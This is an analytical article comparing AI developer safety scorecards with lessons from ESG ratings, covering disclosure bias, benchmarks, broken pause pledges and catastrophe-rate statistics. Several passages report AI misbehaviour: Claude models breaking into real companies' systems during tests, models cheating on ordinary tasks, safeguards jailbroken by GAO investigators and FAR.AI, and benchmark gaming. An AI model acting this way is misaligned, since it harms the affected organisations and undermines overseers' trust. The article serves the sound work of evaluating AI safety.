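Some of the AI scorecards share material, as KLD and MSCI probably did. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also provided the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, but FLI's reviewers do their own scoring. For existential safety, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research and adds newer papers and companies that the list left out.

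This borrowing doesn't seem to produce the 0.90 directly. The five companies stay in the same order when the Index is recalculated without the safety frameworks domain, using the other five letter grades, and also when existential safety is removed as well. The Index agrees equally well with Stanford's ranking of those companies, although FLI lists Stanford's index only as related work and doesn't use its scores.

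All the raters depend on what companies publish, and two of them reward companies for cooperating. This indirect overlap may matter more than what the scorecards share directly. FLI has an indicator for whether a company answered its survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they have the five highest scores. Stanford's researchers found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the companies' effort. A developer with a capable policy team could therefore do well on both scorecards without being any safer, much as large companies do well on ESG ratings.

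Cooperation can't fully explain the agreement, because Anthropic came first among the eight companies the scorecards share without submitting a report to Stanford. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. The correlation between scorecards would be high whether the scores reflected cooperation or seriousness about safety, so it can't distinguish between the two.

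Stanford's work also shows how much evidence a rater can miss. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched for information themselves and also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the researchers did better on an average of eight. They checked everything the agent found and combined the results, so the final scores should reflect more complete evidence than either search alone would have provided. Not every omission would have changed a score, but a rater that searched only once could easily have missed enough to reverse the order of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are six points apart.

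### Reviewers who grade several domains

The Index could have the same rater effect as ESG ratings, because a reviewer may grade a company in several domains. Suppose three reviewers grade each of the six domains, and one of them grades OpenAI a full grade point too high because they like the company. If that reviewer grades only one domain, OpenAI's overall score rises by about 0.06 (1 ÷ 3 ÷ 6). If the reviewer grades all six, it rises by 0.33, more than the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

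Companies that get high grades in one of the Index's domains tend to get high grades in the others. In every domain, Anthropic is first or tied for first, and Mistral is last or tied for last. This could be a rater effect, or Anthropic could really be better at most things. Telling which would require each reviewer's grades, which FLI keeps confidential. Confidentiality may make reviewers more willing to mark down a powerful company, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test that Berg and colleagues ran on ESG ratings.

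SaferAI has a similar weakness. One researcher first scored all 12 companies on three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored them on governance. Two colleagues then reviewed every score. Their review should catch careless mistakes, but reviewers who have already seen a score may be reluctant to change it much. SaferAI does publish its reasons and the passages it relied on for all 780 scores, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check the text. This makes mistakes much easier to find than under the other approach.

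### Scores for policies that no longer apply

AI developers revise their policies faster than raters can assess them. In its paper, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and followed with 3.1 on 2 April, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. FLI's reviewers criticised version 3.0 for replacing this unilateral commitment with one that depends partly on what competitors do, but they credited the current policy with outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. SaferAI's criteria reward both firm commitments and independent checks, so the new version could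 score higher or lower than the old one.

The 0.90 correlation between the Index and SaferAI is therefore based partly on grades for different documents. If Anthropic's SaferAI score fell by two points and nothing else changed, OpenAI would move into first place and the correlation would drop to 0.80. The other scores may be out of date too, since FLI reports that all five companies have published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. FLI dates SaferAI's latest ratings update to July 2026, after the paper.

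Stanford's scores, published in December 2025, cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. By the time of the Summer 2026 Index, Anthropic had released Fable 5.

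## AI developers' scores compared with their models' behaviour and their conduct

The scorecards rank roughly the same developers highest, but this doesn't show whether those developers have safer models or keep more of their promises. The evidence on that is mostly test results, publicised incidents and companies' past pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, also do well on most tests of behaviour. For the other companies, the grades are a weaker guide to how their models behave. The top four companies have all weakened their pledges to pause development.

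### What the 37 indicators record

Based on FLI's summaries, 19 of the indicators in the Summer 2026 Index concern policies or disclosure, 13 concern practices and five concern outcomes.

| Domain | Policy or disclosure | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
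| Information sharing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 5 |

The five outcome indicators are four sets of benchmarks and the record of major safety incidents. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, outcomes would make up about 9% of the overall score, practices 38%, and policies and disclosure 53%. MSCI's 2020 list of metrics also leaned towards practices, but MSCI gave its few performance metrics far more weight.

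Some choices behind this count are debatable. The indicator for whistleblowing culture partly covers past retaliation, so it could count as an outcome, and lobbying on safety laws could count as a practice. Reclassifying both would change the totals to 18, 13 and 6.

Three indicators give credit for signing or endorsing something: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A fourth gives credit for answering FLI's own survey. With equal weights, these four are worth about 7% of the overall score, nearly as much as all the outcome indicators together. Some companies without a safety framework also earned a little credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic. A signature is somewhat useful because it gives critics a promise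 to hold the company to, but signing takes almost no effort.

### Grades for disclosure and grades for harm

Delmas and colleagues found that companies with better environmental reporting tended to do more environmental damage. The Index allows a similar test because it grades Information Sharing separately from Current Harms, the domain that contains all five outcome indicators. The table shows these grades alongside scores on three of the benchmarks that FLI gave its reviewers. Stanford's HELM Safety covers risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure, and lower scores are better in this collection.

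| | Information Sharing | Current Harms | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | B− | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | D | C− | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | D | C− | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
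| DeepSeek | D− | D− | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | D− | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Companies with better grades for disclosure also tend to get better grades for harm. The rank correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.82 when companies with equal grades share a rank. The Index therefore doesn't reproduce the most striking finding about ESG ratings.

This is weak evidence that disclosure is a good guide to harm. With nine companies, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.96. Without the top three companies, the correlation falls to 0.32.

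If the same reviewers graded both domains, a rater effect could also explain part of the correlation. Benchmarks don't have this problem. Across the eight companies with benchmark scores, Information Sharing correlates at 0.78 with the Center for AI Safety's collection, 0.68 with HELM Safety, 0.64 with a fourth benchmark, TrustLLM, and 0.38 with AIR-Bench. Its correlation with the Current Harms grade for the same companies is 0.89. The difference could come from reviewers' general opinions of the companies, or from their knowledge of incidents that benchmarks miss.

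With so few companies, one unusual score can change the result. Google's model scored zero on HELM Safety's test of social bias, probably because the test accepts only exact answers and the model phrased them differently. The model's average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four tests, which suggests that it excludes the zero. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and the correlation between Information Sharing and HELM Safety from 0.68 to 0.46.

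Benchmark scores also change quickly. In November 2025, Z.ai scored 0.55 on AIR-Bench and xAI scored 0.40 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By the end of May 2026, their scores had risen to 0.94 and 0.77. For the seven companies with scores on both dates, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.51. Some of the change comes from testing different kinds of model, since the earlier Z.ai model was a smaller version. But if AIR-Bench rankings change this much in seven months, no grade for a company's policies could match them closely for long.

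Benchmarks measure only proxies for harm, such as whether a model refuses a test question, whereas toxic emissions are themselves harmful. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

### Companies that break the pattern

Meta ranks fourth on Information Sharing but gets a D− for Current Harms. Its Muse Spark model had no scores on the four benchmarks, so reviewers had to rely on Meta's practices and record. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's finding that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, which led to $375 million in penalties. That verdict concerned Meta's platforms, and Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict is partly evidence about social media. Benchmark scores might have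 helped Meta's grade, since its older Llama 4 model scored 0.91 on HELM Safety in another Future of Life Institute (2025) score sheet, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Z.ai and Alibaba disclose little and have no safety framework, yet Alibaba has the highest HELM Safety score and Z.ai the highest AIR-Bench score. Chinese law may help explain this. FLI notes that China's binding rules require security assessments before release and specify what models must refuse. A company that trains its models to meet such rules could score well on refusals without publishing the voluntary policies that count towards many of the Index's indicators.

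Z.ai's result is less impressive than it looks. The company scored 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, while every other company tested scored at least 0.75. Its model probably refuses many harmless requests, which AIR-Bench doesn't penalise. Z.ai also releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, without safeguards against tampering, so someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

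xAI matches Google DeepMind on both Stanford benchmarks and beats it on the Center for AI Safety's collection, but it got an F for Current Harms where Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers gave more weight to what had happened on the social network X. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. The benchmarks test how a language model answers written prompts, so they would not have detected a failure in an image tool. In this case the incident record was the better evidence.

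Incident records are biased against companies with many users, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more lawsuits than an equally careful one with few. FLI's records don't adjust for this. Outsiders also can't establish some outcomes. Press reports suggest that the US military may have used Anthropic's Claude in choosing targets before a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work but gave the company the best grade in the domain.

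### What refusal tests leave out

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a measure on 1 December 2026 that does not include developers' policies. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score (2 × 90 + 95) ÷ 3, or about 92. A model that refused everything would score about 67, although it would score higher than the first model on a pure refusal test like AIR-Bench.

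This measure is a useful check on the AI Safety Index because a company can't raise its score by publishing a document. But Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. It leaves out manipulation, bias and data privacy, where the right response more often depends on judgement or context. Industry partners helped identify the most important harms, and two of Artificial Analysis's main partners, Microsoft and NVIDIA, develop models themselves.

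Refusal tests also miss harm that nobody asked for, which a model could cause even if it refused every request for a bioweapon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

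Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests for some of these other problems, including flattery, manipulative design and cheating on ordinary tasks. In tests of models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The AI Safety Index had given both companies a C for Current Harms in July, when it assessed older models. One grade for a company can't reflect differences this large between its models.

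A July test allows a closer comparison because it included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that the Index assessed. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These results support the Index's high grade for Anthropic and low grade for xAI, but not its equal grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

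Other tests give different results. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index based partly on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 out of 100 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73, although DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index and Google DeepMind got a C. Raters can therefore still disagree when they measure behaviour, because they have to choose which behaviour to test.

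Persistence can also overcome a model's refusals. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. All four refused at first. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the investigators kept trying and, in under 12 hours per platform, got information from each one that the GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

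Even a very low failure rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 300 of them would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰).

### Promises and what companies did

Companies' conduct can also be judged against their promises. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the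 average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures don't show how many promises the companies broke, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret, which is often sensible. Some of the companies also had few model weights to protect. The scoring method is modelled on Stanford's transparency index, so the results are closer to another disclosure score than to an independent test of conduct.

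xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers normally describe a model's safety tests, and did not publish one until the next month. The release did not affect xAI's grade that summer because reviewers had already finished scoring, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

The Summer 2026 Index also allows a direct comparison between companies' whistleblowing policies and their treatment of people who speak up. Reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. FLI calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company undermined them by enforcing an agreement not to criticise it. A scorecard that rated only the policies would not have shown these inconsistencies.

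The most important promises were to pause unilaterally if models approached certain danger thresholds. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges. Reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

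These four companies have the four highest overall grades, but that doesn't mean high grades are associated with broken promises, because Mistral and DeepSeek have no safety framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. A conditional pledge may also be more honest if the company would never have paused alone. Still, a reader who took Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's earlier framework as a guide to the company's future conduct would have been misled.

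A developer's conduct can also be better than its written pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their pledges, but Cotra notes that they later reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

The public knows about Anthropic's break-ins because the company searched for them, first in about 141,000 transcripts and then in 481 million. The first search missed one incident, which Anthropic discovered while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. A developer that never searched would have reported none, so judging conduct by a simple count of incidents would favour the companies that nobody had examined closely, as with workplace violations.

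### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it occurred.

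METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

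Grades on AI safety scorecards depend mostly on safeguards and procedures, so a company's grade can improve while the risk from its models rises. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1%. A later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the same 10% chance of trying, but the company has halved the failure rate of its safeguards. The risk is now 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.25%. The company would deserve a better grade for its safeguards, even though the risk is more than 12 times as high.

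METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. FLI's reviewers didn't have these examples. Anthropic itself can be unaware of how well a safeguard works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests, and had not noticed the gap earlier. Any rater that gave credit for having the filters would have kept giving it throughout those months.

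The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Readers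 therefore get a better-informed judgement than any scorecard offers, but can check less of it.

Neither review contradicts the Index's ranking, because METR assessed one company and didn't compare it with others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what is needed. FLI expressed much the same view by giving the top company a C+.

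### Mistral's objection and the Index's own limits

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, so its business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The company also argues that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe, and that open models help limit this risk because outsiders can examine them (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

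The objection has some merit. Companies lose points on one indicator if users can remove a model's safeguards, which is almost impossible to prevent with open weights. The benchmarks also test Mistral's model without the controls that a careful customer might add. Companies get little credit for openness, although the indicator for user privacy does give credit for models that customers can run privately.

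Openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grade. Current Harms makes up a sixth of the overall score, so even an A in that domain would raise Mistral's score from 0.33 to only about 1.0, a D. Mistral also has no safety framework and no published whistleblower policy, and a company can write both without closing its models. Z.ai, which also releases its weights, came fifth.

Behavioural tests also partly support marking open models down. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Artificial Analysis tests open models without separate safety filters, because someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can leave them out. This is the right way to test for criminal misuse, but it understates how safe the same model is at a bank that keeps its filters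 on.

FLI acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say, so the Index relies on their official reports being truthful. FLI often can't tell whether a company is doing little or only publishing little. The Index has no indicator for how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. FLI advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor, since benchmarks miss harms such as AI-related psychosis and damage to education.

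FLI calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because leaders' public statements diverge from what their companies do. This finding weakens FLI's own method, since about half of the indicators in its scorecard record policies, disclosures and pledges. Reviewers can give these indicators less weight, but readers can't see whether they did.

### Have scorecards changed what developers do?

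FLI says the Index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. The clearest sign of an effect is a published document, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, FLI urged Anthropic to publish its full policy, as OpenAI had done, and by the Summer 2026 edition Anthropic had published one. FLI's advice may have helped, but California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies and gave Anthropic another reason to act.

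Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed framework and ran more safety tests. But upcoming legal deadlines gave it another reason to publish, and FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle.

FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, although there was little interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious stake in the survey's success, and answering it earns a company credit in the Index whether or not the company changes anything else. xAI answered earlier editions but stopped responding this year.

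Four companies weakened their pledges to pause even though FLI was grading their safety frameworks, which is evidence in the other direction. Public criticism was evidently not enough to prevent this, though the companies might have gone further without the Index.

FLI presents its advice as ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". It recommends some real changes, such as stronger safeguards on military use, but much of its advice to the lowest-ranked companies is to publish a framework, a governance structure or a whistleblower policy. That makes sense for companies that have none, but it means the easiest way to get a better grade is to publish policies, as it was for the hypothetical cement maker.

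There seem to be no studies of AI developers like those that tracked hundreds of companies' toxic emissions after KLD first rated them. The Index has graded at most nine companies, and few unrated developers are similar enough to compare with them. Mistral received its first grade in July 2026, but anything it does afterwards could just as easily be a response to European law.

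## Which ESG lessons apply to AI developers and which do not

No studies examine how AI developers respond to grades, so the best evidence comes from industries that outsiders have rated or inspected for longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviews six fields for lessons, including aviation, food safety and financial auditing, but not ESG rating. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) covers both ESG and AI, but its aim is to help investors assess companies that use AI. The conclusions below are this reference's own analysis, except where credited to others.

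### Credit for disclosure

ESG raters tended to score companies higher for publishing more, even when they behaved no better. Raters of AI developers can easily make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues found that the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. Its members may be more careful than other companies, or they may know better what to publish. Raters can't tell which from public documents alone.

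Companies may also have good practices that they don't disclose. *Achieving Responsible AI Through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 28 companies, mostly users of AI such as banks and energy companies. Of these, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% had published one. A rater who assumed that companies without a published policy had none would have been wrong about three quarters of the companies that had one.

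Publishing a safety framework can bind an AI developer in a way that publishing an emissions target usually doesn't bind a cement maker. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Publication also lets staff and journalists notice when a developer breaks a promise.

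Disclosure can make AI less safe, a problem that ESG raters mostly don't face. A cement maker can publish its emissions without endangering anyone, but a developer that explains exactly how it guards its model weights helps thieves. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security should stay confidential for such reasons. The ESG lesson about disclosure therefore applies somewhat more strongly to AI. Raters can fairly credit disclosure in a separate transparency score, but they should keep it out of any grade that readers will take as a measure of safety.

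### Companies' own accounts

ESG raters and AI safety raters both depend heavily on what companies report about themselves, and aviation shows how dangerous that can be. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

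AI raters have one large advantage over ESG raters, because anyone can test a public model. No ESG rater could run one of Shell's refineries to measure its emissions, but FAR.AI could try to break the safeguards of Gemini and Grok and publish how much that cost.

Outsiders have much less of this advantage than developers do. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers in January 2026 mostly had the same access as ordinary customers, seldom had more than a few weeks, and sometimes found that the developer had changed the model during a test. METR has since seen much more at Anthropic, but outsiders still rarely examine models that a developer uses only internally.

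The ESG lesson therefore applies to security, internal models and how a company makes decisions. It applies much less to the behaviour of public models, which raters can test themselves instead of relying on the developer's own test results.

### Averages that hide trade-offs

A company with a poor pollution record can still get a good ESG score if its paperwork is good, and an overall safety grade can hide a weakness in the same way. A developer with an A in five of the AI Safety Index's six domains and an F in risk assessment would score 20 ÷ 6 = 3.33 overall, a B+. That is well above Anthropic's 2.66, even though the developer might not know whether its models could help someone make a bioweapon.

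Averaging also misrepresents how safety measures work together. Suppose two developers each have two measures, scored by how often they work.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| First measure works | 99% of the time | 49.5% of the time |
| Second measure works | 0% of the time | 49.5% of the time |
| Average score | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| If both are filters: attacks that get through | 1% | 25.5% |
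| If one is a test and the other a response: dangers dealt with | 0% | 24.5% |

If both measures are filters, an attack has to get past both, so A is far safer. If the first is a test that finds dangerous abilities and the second is what the company does about them, A finds nearly every danger and fixes none. The averages are equal in both cases. (The figures assume that the two measures succeed or fail independently.)

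The problem may be easier to fix for AI. In ESG ratings, people disagree about how much a tonne of carbon should count against a case of discrimination, and research can't settle this because it is a disagreement about values. The parts of a scorecard for catastrophic risk all serve the same goal, so there is in principle a right way to combine them, though nobody knows what it is. However, the Index also covers user privacy and military work, and combining those with catastrophic risk raises the same kind of disagreement as in ESG.

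The lesson applies fully to AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already publishes a grade for each domain, which helps readers who look past the overall grade. FLI could also cap the overall grade of any developer that fails a domain the others depend on, such as risk assessment.

### Procedures that don't achieve their purpose

A cement maker that faithfully carries out energy audits can check its fuel bills to see whether the audits reduce its energy use, but AI developers have no comparable way to check whether their safety practices reduce the worst AI risks.

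Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's direction, companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned two of the most popular approaches, studying a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A developer could do both diligently and still be unable to stop a model it caught misbehaving.

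Financial auditing, which is much older, still has this problem. Brundage and colleagues report that inspectors have repeatedly criticised US audit firms for box-ticking that risks missing systemic problems.

Developers can get quick feedback on some AI safeguards. They can hire people to attack a filter, see whether anyone gets past it, and fix the weaknesses they find, as companies have long done with their computer networks. Research that has not yet produced a working safeguard may also be well worth doing, and a rater could reasonably give credit for it as research.

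The ESG lesson that scores for practice can diverge from real-world impact applies less to filters against misuse than it did to environmental policies. It applies more to procedures for loss of control, because a developer may not be able to find out whether those procedures work until it badly needs them.

### No counterpart to measured emissions

Researchers found the flaws in ESG ratings by comparing them with companies' emissions, spills and fines. That method requires many outcomes. If 500 companies each have a 14% chance of a major spill in a year, about 70 of them will have one, which is enough to see whether the highly rated companies spill less.

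No AI developer has caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen that kills thousands. If nine developers have each been building advanced models for five years, a round figure that is too high for some of them, that gives 45 developer-years without a catastrophe.

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate *r* per developer-year, independently of one another, then over *T* developer-years:

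Chance of no catastrophe = e^(−*rT*)

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *rT* = 3.0, so:

Upper bound = 3 ÷ *T* = 3 ÷ 45 ≈ 6.7% a year

The 6.7% figure is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the risk. Nine developers at that rate would cause an average of 0.6 catastrophes a year, with about a 45% chance of at least one in any year.

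Showing that the catastrophe rate is below 0.1% a year would take 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 developer-years, or more than three centuries with nine developers. Ranking developers by their records is even less feasible, because five years without a catastrophe would give every developer the same upper bound of 0.6 catastrophes a year, however careful or reckless it is.

These assumptions mostly make the record look more informative than it is. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because today's models can do far more than those of five years ago. If only the latest year is relevant, there are nine developer-years and the bound rises to 33%. Developers copy one another's methods, so their failures may not be independent. The record also could not include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

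AI does have some measurable outcomes, such as how often a model breaks out of a test environment or how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards. For everyday harms like fraud, these come close to measuring actual harm. For catastrophic risk they are only warning signs, and nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment correspond to one disaster. So the central method of the ESG research, checking scores against results, works for common harms but not for the rarest and most severe ones.

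### What happened at Texas City

If results are too rare to learn from, raters might do better to rate practice after all. The best-known example is an oil refinery.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries.

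The panel distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and had greatly reduced its injury rates. Izundu, in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The injury rates were real outcomes, but they did not measure process safety.

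The regulator had a similar weakness. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the investigation board criticised the federal workplace safety agency for not enforcing its process safety standard at refineries, and for the side effects of concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. In its opening statement, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that a long time without an accident doesn't mean all is well and can make people complacent.

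Practice can be better evidence than outcomes. Suppose half of all refineries are sound, with a 0.1% chance of a major explosion each year, and half are unsound, with a 2% chance. Ten years without an explosion raises the probability that a refinery is sound from 50% to only 55%. Suppose also that inspectors pass 90% of sound refineries and 30% of unsound ones. A single pass raises the probability from 50% to 75%, as much as about 57 years without an explosion would.

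This is the best argument for scorecards that grade practice, and it largely succeeds. A rater who ignored procedures and waited for disasters would learn too little, and only after the harm was done. But the argument depends on inspectors being able to tell a sound refinery from an unsound one. If they only read the company's manuals, they might pass 90% of the sound refineries and 80% of the unsound ones. A pass would then raise the probability that a refinery is sound from 50% to just 53%, a smaller increase than ten years without a disaster would give.

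The Baker Panel's charter called for a thorough review of safety culture, management systems and oversight, and the CSB reports that the panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries. Texas City therefore supports inspections with inside access to a company, which AI scorecards don't rely on. The panel also began its work after 15 people had died, when it had good reason to expect problems, so the case doesn't show that the same inspectors would have warned of them a year earlier.

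Refinery inspectors can draw on a long history of explosions to learn which practices matter. Stelling and colleagues note that the industries they borrowed their criteria from also became safer by learning from accidents. The criteria are a sensible starting point, but nobody has yet been able to find out which of them prevent AI accidents.

Refusal tests could mislead AI developers as injury rates misled BP before the Texas City explosion. The tests are easy to repeat, and scores improve quickly. A developer can be justly proud of them, but they reveal little about whether it could contain a model that tried to escape. After the explosion, the CSB called for new indicators and better incident reporting, but didn't tell BP to stop measuring outcomes. CBS News reports that the panel also wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years.

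### Effects through rivals

A cement maker's impact depends partly on whether its sales replace a dirtier rival's. An AI developer's net effect on risk is how much its existence and conduct change total risk, including through what its rivals do because of it. These effects on rivals could outweigh everything the developer does itself.

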